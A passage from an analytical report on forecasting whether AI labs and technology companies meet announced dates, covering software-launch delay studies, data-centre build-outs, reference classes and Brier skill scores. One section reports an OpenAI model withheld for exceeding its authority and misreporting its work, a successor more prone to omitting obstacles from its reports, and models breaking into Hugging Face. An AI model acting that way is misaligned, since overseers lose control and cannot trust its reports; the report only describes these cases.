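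Comparing the labs by their number of failures would be unfair to Anthropic, because a lab that publishes no dates can't miss any. Anthropic has two recorded failures to meet an original date partly because it published seven dates and a log of what happened to them.

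## How often technology companies meet announced dates

Technology companies announce far more product launches than safety goals, so researchers have counted more than a hundred launch dates in a single sample, compared with seven dates for Anthropic's roadmap. These samples are large enough to show how a grace period changes the on-time rate and which launches tend to be late, but a forecaster still has to decide how closely a product launch resembles a safety promise.

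### Two counts of product launches

In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao studied 123 software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. The products came out 3.5 months late on average, and only six came out early. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan note that about 47% of these products were more than three months late.

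The length of the delay was almost uncorrelated with how far ahead the company had set the date (a correlation of 0.02). Applying Kahneman and Tversky's percentage overruns to time would therefore add too much to distant software dates and too little to near ones. Adding the same number of months to each date would work better.

Bayus and his colleagues took their products from an editor's list of prominent software that had shipped. The list leaves out products that companies announced but never released, so 53% is too high an estimate of the share of all announced products that arrived within three months. Companies cancelled more than 30% of the 8,000 American software projects in a 1995 Standish Group survey, which Wu and colleagues cite. Many of those were probably internal projects that nobody had announced, but if companies also cancelled 30% of announced products, the share arriving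 within three months would fall to 37%.

The prominence of the products could bias the rate in either direction. Prominent software may be more ambitious than most, which would make it later. But it also tends to come from larger companies, where Bayus and his colleagues found long delays were less common.

Wu and colleagues wrote to 1,252 people, mostly heads of marketing, at computer hardware, software and telecommunications businesses, and asked each to describe the latest product their business had announced in advance during the previous two years. Of the 201 who replied, 113 had such a product and gave usable answers. Thirty-three of the 113 products (29%, Wilson interval 22% to 38%) came out by the announced date. The other 80 were 1 to 52 weeks late, with an average delay of 9.3 weeks.

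The grace period explains most of the gap between 29% and 53%. Wu and colleagues published only the average and range of the delays, but these limit how many delays could have been long. Eighty products with an average delay of 9.3 weeks were late by about 744 weeks in total. If 49 of them had been more than 13 weeks late, including the one that took 52, the total would have been at least 755 weeks, even if every other late product was only a week late. So at most 48 were more than three months late, and at least 65 of the 113 products arrived within three months of their announced dates.

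| Grace period | Bayus and colleagues, 123 products | Wu and colleagues, 113 products |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 5% (six came early) | 29% |
| Three months | 53% | At least 57% |
| One year | – | 100% |

The 100% figure shows that this sample, like the editor's list, leaves out products that never shipped. Only 16% of the executives replied, and those with embarrassing delays may have been less willing to, despite being promised anonymity. Executives who replied only after reminders answered much like those who replied early, which slightly eases this concern.

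### Which launches are late

Wu and colleagues also asked about the product and the company, mostly on seven-point scales, and tested which answers were associated with longer delays. In the table, the p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if no link existed.

| Feature | Delay | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Departments coordinate well | Shorter | Below 0.001 |
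| Top managers insist on punctual launches | Shorter | 0.016 |
| Company announced the product to answer or pre-empt a rival | Longer | 0.016 |
| Product will take sales from the company's existing ones | Longer | 0.035 |
| Product is technically innovative | Longer | 0.040 |
| Makers of complementary products do not depend on the company | Shorter | 0.083 |
| Company dominates its market | Shorter | 0.084 |

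The last two links are weak and would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The fourth surprised the researchers, who had expected a company to hurry when customers were putting off purchases to wait for the new model. Osborne Computer, for example, went bankrupt after it announced its next computer too early and customers stopped buying its existing ones. The researchers found the opposite. Their explanation is that, as the launch approaches, managers become more reluctant to replace a product that sells well.

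Coordination between departments has the strongest link to delay, but it is also the feature outsiders are least able to see. Hindsight may explain part of the link, because the same executive reported both the delay and the coordination after the launch. Someone whose product came out six months late is likely to remember the departments as working badly together.

For a new AI model, the features that outsiders can see give mixed evidence about how long a delay to expect. The model is usually innovative and competes with a rival's, and both traits were associated with longer delays. But the largest labs also have strong market positions and partners that could take their business elsewhere, both of which were associated with shorter delays.

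### Deliberate vaporware

Vaporware is a product that a company announces but delivers very late or not at all. The word often implies that the company meant to deceive. Bayus and his colleagues argued that some announcements of products that ship late are deliberate signals to rivals. If two companies are considering the same kind of product and one announces that it will launch in six months, the other may expect to arrive second and drop its plans. The first company then benefits even if its product takes another year.

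Announcements can affect rivals. When IBM announced a new disk-storage system for mainframe computers, sales at EMC, the market leader, stopped growing. In 1995 an American judge warned that Microsoft could protect its dominant position by aggressively announcing products whenever a rival launched a better one.

But rivals know about this trick and would ignore announced dates if companies never met them. Missing a date is also expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), whom Wu and colleagues cite, studied 101 companies that announced delays and found that their market value fell by an average of 5.25%.

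The survey's link between rivalry and delay is consistent with deliberate vaporware but doesn't prove it. A company rushing to answer a rival may announce, in good faith, a product it has barely started to design. Proving intent usually takes internal emails or minutes, which outsiders seldom see.

Both explanations make a date less reliable when a lab announces it in response to a rival's launch, so a forecaster doesn't need to determine the lab's intent. The adjustment should be small, because in the survey, going from the lowest to the highest score for competitive motives added less than three weeks to the estimated delay. Even a date set without pressure from rivals is likely to be missed, since most of the products in the survey were late.

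### A model withheld on safety grounds

The two product studies measured rates. The AI cases below, from 2025 and 2026, are only illustrations, because they are a handful of well-reported examples, nearly all involving OpenAI. Delays get more news coverage than dates that are met, so a percentage calculated from these cases would mean very little.

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, would come out "soon", according to Fortune (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, as Gulf News reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A scorer cannot count this as a kept promise, because a launch in November might also have passed for "soon".

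The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did have a planned release date, in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

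OpenAI dropped the October date before it arrived, so the verdict is "withdrawn", which counts as not kept. A strict scorer might exclude the case because the date seems to have become public through the newspaper's report rather than a statement by OpenAI.

OpenAI kept another promise by giving up this date. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that it also paused training of its most advanced models in late September. The promise to keep its standards ahead of the risks has no due date, so a count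 of dated commitments includes only the abandoned launch.

OpenAI may deserve only limited credit for withholding GPT-6.1. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so the company might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it wrote in the system card that this model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That resembles one of the faults for which it had withheld GPT-6.1, though it may have been much milder in the later model.

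OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter safety requirements slow down releases. Software companies in the 1990s had no such requirements, so their record may overstate how often AI labs will meet their launch dates. But a lab that expects the extra tests to take time can set later dates, which could eliminate the effect on punctuality.

### Data centres promised and running

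Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the plan's seven American sites based partly on satellite images, put their planned capacity at more than 9 gigawatts (GW), about as much power as New York City uses at its peak. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was running, about 7% of the planned capacity. This percentage is not a success rate, because Epoch AI did not expect builders to finish five of the sites until the end of 2028.

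The only site due for completion in 2026 was Abilene, Texas, with eight buildings and about 1.2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that two were running in March and the other six were due by the middle of the year. Also in March, WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reported that the same six were due by the end of the year.

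Even the capacity already running was hard to establish. On 17 April, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that it went back to two five days later, because a post by Oracle implied that the site had only 200 megawatts in use, or about 300 including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI also moved its estimated date for the last two buildings from July to November. An independent grader with satellite images had overestimated the running capacity by a factor of two, and corrected the error only because the company published a figure.

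In early November, four months after the mid-year date, Abilene was probably running at less than 60% of its planned capacity. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's data, did not list it among the five largest operating data centres at that time. The fifth largest had computing power equal to 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for comparing sites, and Epoch AI expected a finished Abilene to equal about a million.

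Whether this counts as a missed date depends on what the builders had to complete. A building can be finished before all its chips are installed and switched on. At another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer's date of late 2026 for the first building is for handing it over to the tenant, not for full operation.

Whether to count contracts or working machines matters even more for OpenAI's largest target. The company says it has already reached its 2029 goal of 10 GW of American computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But it had contracted for at least 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, which is too little time to build that much. OpenAI met the goal years early if signed contracts are enough, but if the computers must be running, the goal can't be judged until the end of 2029.

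| Promise | Date given | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-6 Astra | "Soon" | Release began two days later | Not counted |
| Release GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | OpenAI held it back in September | Withdrawn |
| Complete Abilene's last six buildings | Mid-2026 | Probably under 60% of planned capacity running in November | Missed if the chips must be running, otherwise unknown |
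| Deliver several Oracle sites for OpenAI | 2027 | Oracle reportedly changed the date to 2028 | Moved |
| Reach 10 GW of American capacity | 2029 | OpenAI says it has done so, counting contracts | Not yet due |

The Oracle entry relies on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*. They blamed the delays on shortages of labour and materials, which a lab can do little about.

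Several published percentages for the whole industry are forecasts rather than base rates. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data-centre projects due that year, with a combined demand of 16 GW, and expected 30% to 50% of them to slip (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). The satellite-analysis company SynMax estimated that about 40% of sites were at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, though the companies involved denied that they were behind schedule. TechSpot did report on outcomes, saying that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, but a forecaster would need to know which projects that figure covers before using it.

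Sightline's own figures suggest that its forecast may be too low when measured by capacity. Up to 11 of the 16 GW showed no sign of construction in February, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Even a project that started in March 2026 and took 12 months would not open until March 2027, so as much as 69% of the capacity would be late at normal building speeds. The share of projects that are late could still be lower if the unstarted ones were unusually large.

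A company can build quickly and still miss a date if it promised something faster. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Sightline's 140 projects could provide the missing measured rate. They form a cohort defined by due date, and the firm listed them before anyone knew the outcomes. A scorer could check each one from January 2027, but would first have to decide whether a project counts as complete when the building is finished or only when the computers inside are running.

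## From a base rate to a forecast for one commitment

Anthropic's promise of a proposal on embedded evaluators is an announcement by a technology company, a promise by an AI lab, a goal in Anthropic's roadmap and a promise to write a document. Each description puts it in a different reference class, with a different rate of kept dates. This is the reference-class problem, and probability theory cannot resolve it, because each rate correctly summarises its own cases.

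### Candidate classes

| Reference class | Kept | Rate | Resemblance to the evaluator proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology products announced in advance | 33 of 113 | 29% | Other companies, different work |
| AI companies' dated promises of all kinds | 14 of 24 | 58% | Same industry |
| Other AI companies' promises to write and publish a document | 7 of 14 | 50% | Same kind of work |
| All Anthropic's roadmap goals | 4 of 7 | 57% | Same company, but some goals were much harder |
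| Anthropic's roadmap goals that needed only a document or an announcement | 3 of 3 | 100% | Same company, same kind of work |

The figure for AI companies' promises of all kinds combines the 16 Seoul promises, Anthropic's seven roadmap goals and xAI's late revision of its framework. The figure for other companies' documents covers the 13 Seoul signatories that still had a framework to write, plus xAI's revision. Both figures leave out model releases and data centres because most of those cases came from news reports about delays.

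The closest reference class has only three cases, and anyone who defines it now already knows the outcomes. It also makes Anthropic's record look slightly better than it is, because one of the three documents was an internal report that no outsider has seen, and Anthropic met another goal by announcing that it would not set a new one.

Forecasters of company sales face the same choice between many loosely similar cases and a few close ones. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2022) used records of 21,808 American firms to test which kind of similarity mattered. For each firm, it built separate classes of past cases that resembled the firm on one measure, and checked how well each class predicted the spread of later sales growth. Past operating margins (operating profit as a share of sales) worked particularly well.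 Twenty-four promises are too few for such a test, so a forecaster has to choose the class by judgement, preferably before looking at the rates.

### A weighted average

A forecaster doesn't have to pick a single class. Partial pooling, which moves a short record towards a broader rate, gives a weighted average of two classes:

forecast = w × narrow rate + (1 − w) × broad rate, where w = n/(n + m).

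Here n is the number of cases in the narrow class and m is the number of imaginary promises kept at the broad rate. If the correlation between one lab's promises is 0.2, the middle of the range suggested by the medical data, m is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4. Anthropic's three documents then get a weight of 3/7 and the other companies' documents get 4/7:

3/7 × 100% + 4/7 × 50% = 71%.

A correlation of 0.1 would give 63%, and a correlation of 0.3 would give 78%. The choice of narrow class matters about as much. Using all seven roadmap goals gives 55%, and using only the policy framework, the one document Anthropic had promised to publish, gives 60%.

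The 113 product launches barely change the forecast, although they far outnumber everything else. Pooling them with the other companies' documents in the same way lowers the broad rate from 50% to 45% and the forecast from 71% to 69%. There are enough launches to give a precise rate for launches, but they differ too much from this commitment for that precision to help much.

### Acts nobody promised

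Forecasting websites have many questions about AI labs, but an outcome belongs in the record of kept and broken commitments only if the lab had promised the action. *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), a Metaculus question from September 2023, covered three labs. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had created such a committee, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not. This result of one in three doesn't measure how well the labs keep their commitments, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not promised to create a committee.

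The mistake is worse in the other direction, when a forecaster applies a rate for promises to something that outsiders only hope a lab will do. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance of doing this before 2026, Microsoft 25%, Meta 14% and xAI 11%. The average for all 17 companies was below 10%, so the forecasters expected one or two of them to do it. The 58% rate for AI companies' promises would have predicted about ten. The forecasts were low partly because the year was nearly over, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

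Companies mostly promise things they already intend to do, which is probably the main reason promised acts happen more often than unpromised ones. A new promise can also move a question from the unpromised class to the promised one. In September 2026, Anthropic and Google signed the White House accord, which includes a board committee to oversee their safety controls, so a question about whether either company will have such a committee is now about a promise, though one without a date.

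### Reasons to adjust the rate

It makes sense to adjust a forecast for a feature of the promise only if the reference class doesn't already reflect that feature. The 71% rate covers only documents and announcements, so being a document is no reason to raise the forecast for the evaluator proposal further. A forecaster who started from the 57% rate for all Anthropic's goals could raise the forecast for that reason.

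How much to add is unclear. Of the six roadmap goals with a clear verdict, Anthropic met all three that needed only a document or an announcement, and one of the three that needed research or engineering. If the four successes were distributed at random among the six goals, they would include all three of the document or announcement goals one time in five. This is therefore weak evidence that such goals are more likely to be met, although it agrees with common sense.

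The evidence is better for promises that could cost the company money or restrict what it can do. In the Seoul group, with the same companies and the same deadline, the rate was 63% for any safety framework but 44% or 38% for one that also set risk thresholds and conditions for halting work. Any extra requirement would have lowered the rate somewhat, even one that placed no real burden on the company, so a forecaster should subtract at most the gap of 19 to 25 percentage points.

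Anthropic's goal for 15 January 2027, a proposal on the pace of AI development, has a clause that lets the company explain itself instead of delivering. Such a clause must make a promise easier to keep, because it adds a second way to succeed. This justifies a higher probability, but the only precedent is the data-retention follow-up, and one case is too few to estimate how much higher. Anthropic gave itself no such alternative for the evaluator proposal.

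A lab plausibly keeps more of the promises it can carry out alone, but nobody has compared the rates. Embedded evaluation shows how a second party can complicate a promise. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both had said that evaluators should be editorially independent. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic can write a policy paper on embedded evaluation without waiting for such negotiations to end.

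A forecaster should raise the probability for a legal duty only if the regulator has a record of penalising breaches. Organisations reported only 41% of clinical trials on time when the law required it but the regulator fined nobody. California can fine a lab that breaks its own safety framework, but the law is too new to have a record of penalties.

Vague wording can raise or lower the probability that a commitment is judged kept, depending on the grader. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this may satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms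 it or Apollo can establish it independently. Only a lenient grader would call the pledge kept. For such a promise, it is best to estimate separately the chance that the company delivers something in time and the chance that the graders accept it.

Several of these features tend to occur together. A costly promise often also requires research and depends on other companies, so subtracting the full amount for each feature would count much of the same difficulty more than once.

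### Updating as the date approaches

A promise that is still open late in its period is less likely to be kept than it was at the start, because some of the successes would already have arrived. Suppose companies keep 70% of their promises, and 60% of the kept ones arrive in the last tenth of the period. Out of 100 promises, 28 arrive before the last tenth begins. That leaves 72 open, of which 42 will arrive on time and 30 will not, so the probability for each is

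0.42/0.72 = 0.58.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × (share of kept promises still open)/(share of broken promises still open).

In the example, the odds start at 7:3. Multiplying by 0.6/1 gives 4.2:3, which is again 58%.

The example assumes that every broken promise stays open until the deadline, but companies announce some failures earlier, by moving a date or dropping a goal. If they announce a third of them before the last tenth, 20 of the 30 failures are still open, and the probability is 42/62, or 68%. An unchanged date is therefore weak evidence that the company will keep its promise, provided the forecaster has checked the date recently. Anthropic, for example, moved the date for Phase 1 of its secure-environment project ten days before the deadline.

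The result also depends on how late successful promises usually arrive. Anthropic's few successes came very late:

| Goal Anthropic kept | Length of period | Finished | Share of period used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy framework | 132 days | 21 days early | 84% |
| Data-retention follow-up | 42 days | 5 days early | 88% |
| Data-retention report | 41 days | 3 days early | 93% |
| Inference-verification prototype | 181 days | On the day | 100% |

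Two of the four, or 50%, arrived in the last tenth of the period, which is close to the 60% in the example. Clinical-trial reports also came in much faster as their deadline approached. For promises like these, silence at the halfway point should barely change a forecast.

Forecasters also have to keep looking for new evidence. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models forecast 230 past events at several dates, with and without being able to search the news published by each date. They measured error with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. With the news, the models' average score improved from 0.670 for forecasts made in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 for those made in the final third. Without it, the average score stayed flat. Most of the questions had more than two possible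 answers, so these scores aren't comparable with scores for yes-or-no promises. But the comparison suggests that forecasting later helps only if the forecaster checks what has happened in the meantime.

### The forecast for 15 December

On 6 December 2026, a forecaster wants the probability that Anthropic will keep its promise to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by the end of 15 December. Under the model resolution rule, the promise is kept only if a document on Anthropic's website makes recommendations on funding, access and independence. Amodei published his November essay on his personal website, so it does not currently count.

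The forecast starts from the weighted average of 71%, or odds of 5:2. Anthropic set the goal on 19 October, 57 days before the deadline, and by 6 December 48 of those days (84%) have passed. The policy framework came out at almost exactly this point in its period, and the other two documents came out later, so about two thirds of kept promises would not yet be fulfilled. Anthropic still listed the original date on 24 November, but that was three weeks before the deadline, too early to rule out a late postponement like the one for Phase 1, so it doesn't raise the forecast. Multiplying 5:2 by 2/3 gives 5:3, or 63%.

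The details of the case are more encouraging than this. Anthropic had taken a position on each topic before it set the date. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), it said in September that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluators. It had also described the access it had in mind as comparable to an employee's, and in October it wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Turning these positions into a short policy paper should not take eight weeks. Apollo Research did something similar in less than a month when it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on 30 September, in response to calls for embedded evaluation earlier that month. Anthropic also has a reason to hurry, since the new Congress takes office in January.

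Other details suggest a delay. In June, Anthropic released its policy framework together with an essay by Amodei (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay called for evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), but it seems to have come out without a separate proposal. If the proposal had been ready, Anthropic could naturally have published it the same day. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October that some of Amodei's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But Anthropic set its deadline at about the same time, so it presumably allowed for this.

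Independence may also be an awkward topic for Anthropic. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. If it recommends that governments guarantee evaluators full control over what they publish, critics will point to its own contracts. Mowshowitz already argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

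Taken together, these details might lead a forecaster to put the chance that Anthropic will publish a proposal in time at 90%. Kahneman and Tversky advise weighting such an impression by how reliable similar ones have proved, but a forecaster with no record of predicting whether labs keep their promises cannot measure that. A compromise is to go halfway between the base rate and 90%, which gives 76%.

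The graders must also accept the document. Anthropic's goal covers the same three topics as the resolution rule, so a proposal will probably address them all. But it might only list options for one of them, or recommend further study. A 90% chance of acceptance seems reasonable, though this figure is also a judgement.

| Step | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rate for similar promises | 3/7 × 100% + 4/7 × 50% | 71% |
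| Still open after 84% of the period | 5:2 × 2/3 = 5:3 | 63% |
| Details of the case, given half weight | Halfway between 63% and 90% | 76% |
| Graders accept the document | 76% × 0.9 | 69% |

The inputs are too rough to distinguish 69% from 70%, so the final forecast is rounded to 70%. The least certain input is the weight given to the details. The forecast would be 56% with no weight on them and 81% with full weight. The choice of reference class matters less by this stage. Starting from the 55% base rate, which includes all seven roadmap goals, would lower the forecast to about 60%.

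The outcome is still unknown on 6 December. The forecaster should record the 70% with its date, leave it unchanged, and enter any later forecast separately. If Anthropic is equally likely to publish on each of the nine remaining days, and has published nothing by the end of 12 December, the probability falls to 44%. If it has still published nothing by the end of 14 December, the probability falls to 21%. But if half of all on-time proposals appear on the final day, as Anthropic's prototype did, the probability at the end of 14 December is still 54%.

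## The base-rate control and the skill score

One outcome cannot show whether 70% was a good forecast for Anthropic's evaluator proposal, so a scorer compares many forecasts with a control, a simple rule such as giving every promise the base rate. Without a control, a forecaster who knows very little can look accurate. Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique* supposes that it rains in Los Angeles on one summer day in a hundred. Anyone who forecasts "no rain" every day in July and August will be right about 99% of the time. Similarly, if labs keep 90% of their promises, a forecaster who gives every promise a 90% chance will score well without reading any announcements.

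### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. The outcome is 1 if the lab kept its promise and 0 if the verdict is missed, moved or withdrawn. A scorer has to leave out promises with an unknown verdict. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the lab keeps the promise and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The worst possible score is 1, for being certain and wrong every time.

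Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by forecasting something other than what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that a promise has probability q but announces p. The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can change only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q, so reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% would expect an average error of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%.

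Brier's version adds the squared error for "rain" to the one for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Most people now use the version that runs from 0 to 1, as does *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of how well AI models forecast. Brier's figures below are halved to match.

### What a constant forecast scores

Suppose a forecaster gives every promise the same probability p, and labs keep a share f of them. A share f of the forecasts then scores (1 − p)² and the rest score p², so the Brier score is

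f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f(1 − f) + (p − f)².

If labs keep a share p of their promises, a constant forecast f has an average Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The first term is the best score any constant forecast can get, and the second is the penalty for using the wrong rate. Always forecasting 90% scores 0.09 if labs keep 90% of their promises, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 if they keep half.

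Whether a Brier score of 0.1 is good depends on the base rate, which is why Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, could not give a simple answer. The score would be excellent for promises that labs keep half the time. For promises that they keep 90% of the time, it is slightly worse than the score from always forecasting 90%. A scorer also cannot use raw scores to rank two forecasters if one predicted policy papers and the other predicted data centres, because the first may have had easier questions.

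### Climatology and the skill score

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since it is easier to predict whether it will rain in a desert than in a changeable climate. They correct for this by comparing each forecast with climatology, the long-run frequency of the event at that place and time of year. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, the standard for comparison is often a 30-year average.

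Brier advised forecasters with no skill to predict the climatological probabilities. In his example, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. If the climatological rate had been 20%, forecasting that every time would have scored 0.22.

The skill score expresses such a comparison as a proportion:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(control's Brier score).

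Brier's forecasters had a skill of about 57% over the 20% control. A skill of zero means the forecaster did as well as the control, and a negative skill means the forecaster did worse. Only a forecaster who was certain and right every time could reach 100%.

### Twenty commitments

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for 20 commitments, of which labs keep 14. The forecaster says 85% for 14 of them and 40% for the other six.

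| Forecast | Outcome | Commitments | Squared error of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Kept | 12 | 0.0225 | 0.270 |
| 0.85 | Not kept | 2 | 0.7225 | 1.445 |
| 0.40 | Kept | 2 | 0.3600 | 0.720 |
| 0.40 | Not kept | 4 | 0.1600 | 0.640 |
| All | | 20 | | 3.075 |

Dividing 3.075 by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.154. Almost half of the total comes from the two broken promises that the forecaster had thought very likely to be kept.

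The forecaster's skill depends on the control:

| Control | Probability given to every promise | Control's Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate from earlier promises, fixed beforehand | 60% | 0.22 | 30% |
| Rate among these 20 promises | 70% | 0.21 | 27% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 39% |
| Taking the lab at its word | 100% | 0.30 | 49% |

Someone promoting these 20 forecasts could therefore report 49% skill, while a critic could report 27% by choosing a different control. Readers can't interpret a skill score unless the scorer names the control. Even then, with only 20 commitments, luck could explain a skill score of 30%.

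A skill of 30% can also be better than it sounds. Wheatcroft (2019) objects in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a skill of 100% requires perfect foresight, which forecasters usually cannot reach. If the true chances in this example were 12/14 for the first group and 2/6 for the second, a forecaster who knew them exactly would still expect a score of about 0.152. That is a skill of 31% over the 60% control, so our forecaster's 30% would be close to the best that could be expected.

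Wheatcroft also objects that skill scores are biased in small samples. Suppose two methods predict a quantity such as temperature, with independent errors of the same typical size. Over 20 forecasts, either method will have an average skill of −11% relative to the other, although they are equally good. This happens because the skill score divides by the control's error, and when that error is small by chance, the result can be very negative. The bias will be a different size for promises, where the forecaster and the control are scored on the same outcomes. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. Here it is 0.22 − 0.154 = 0.066. Publishing both Brier scores lets readers calculate either measure.

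### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can beat the control by getting the overall level right or by telling strong promises from weak ones. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these abilities by splitting the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, a scorer groups the promises that received the same forecast, so that the earlier formula applies within each group. If the forecast was P and labs kept a share g of the group, the group's score is g(1 − g) + (P − g)². The average of (P − g)² over all promises is the miscalibration, which is zero if g equals P in every group, as when labs keep 85% of the promises that received an 85% forecast. The average of g(1 − g) equals f(1 − f) minus the average of (g − f)², where f is the share of all promises that labs kept.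 The average of (g − f)² is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' rates of kept promises are from the overall rate. The remaining term, f(1 − f), is the uncertainty, which is also the score of the control that uses the sample's own rate.

For the 20 commitments, the terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.857)² + 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.333)² | 0.001 |
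| Resolution | 0.7 × (0.857 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0.333 − 0.7)² | 0.058 |
| Uncertainty | 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.001 − 0.058 + 0.210 | 0.154 |

(The terms add up to 0.154 before rounding.) The forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated, and all the skill comes from resolution. Someone who said 70% for every promise would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution and no skill over the sample's own rate.

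Suppose a bolder forecaster sorts the promises into the same two groups but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second. The resolution is still 0.058, because the groups are the same. But four of the 20 forecasts are completely wrong, so the Brier score is 0.20, and this overconfidence reduces the skill over the sample's own rate from 27% to 5%.

Brier's colleagues at the US Weather Bureau had a milder form of this problem. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained more often when they forecast a higher probability, so they could tell wet periods from dry ones. But when they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

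A scorer can correct such errors after the fact, for example by reading this forecaster's "80% or more" as 50%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that no such statistical correction can improve resolution. A poorly calibrated forecaster who can tell which promises are in trouble may therefore be more useful than a well-calibrated one who cannot.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a method that shows how much correction could improve a score. Applied here, it replaces each forecast with the share of promises that labs kept in its group, 12/14 or 2/6, and scores the result. The difference between the old and new scores is the miscalibration. For the bolder forecaster, the score improves from 0.20 to 0.152.

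But that improvement uses outcomes the forecaster did not yet have. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split calculated from a sample overestimates how well a forecaster could score by recalibrating. With six promises in a group, the observed 2/6 could easily have been 1/6 or 3/6. The split also needs several promises with the same forecast, so a scorer has to round forecasts such as 83%, 86% and 87%, and the result can depend on the rounding.

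### Which control is fair

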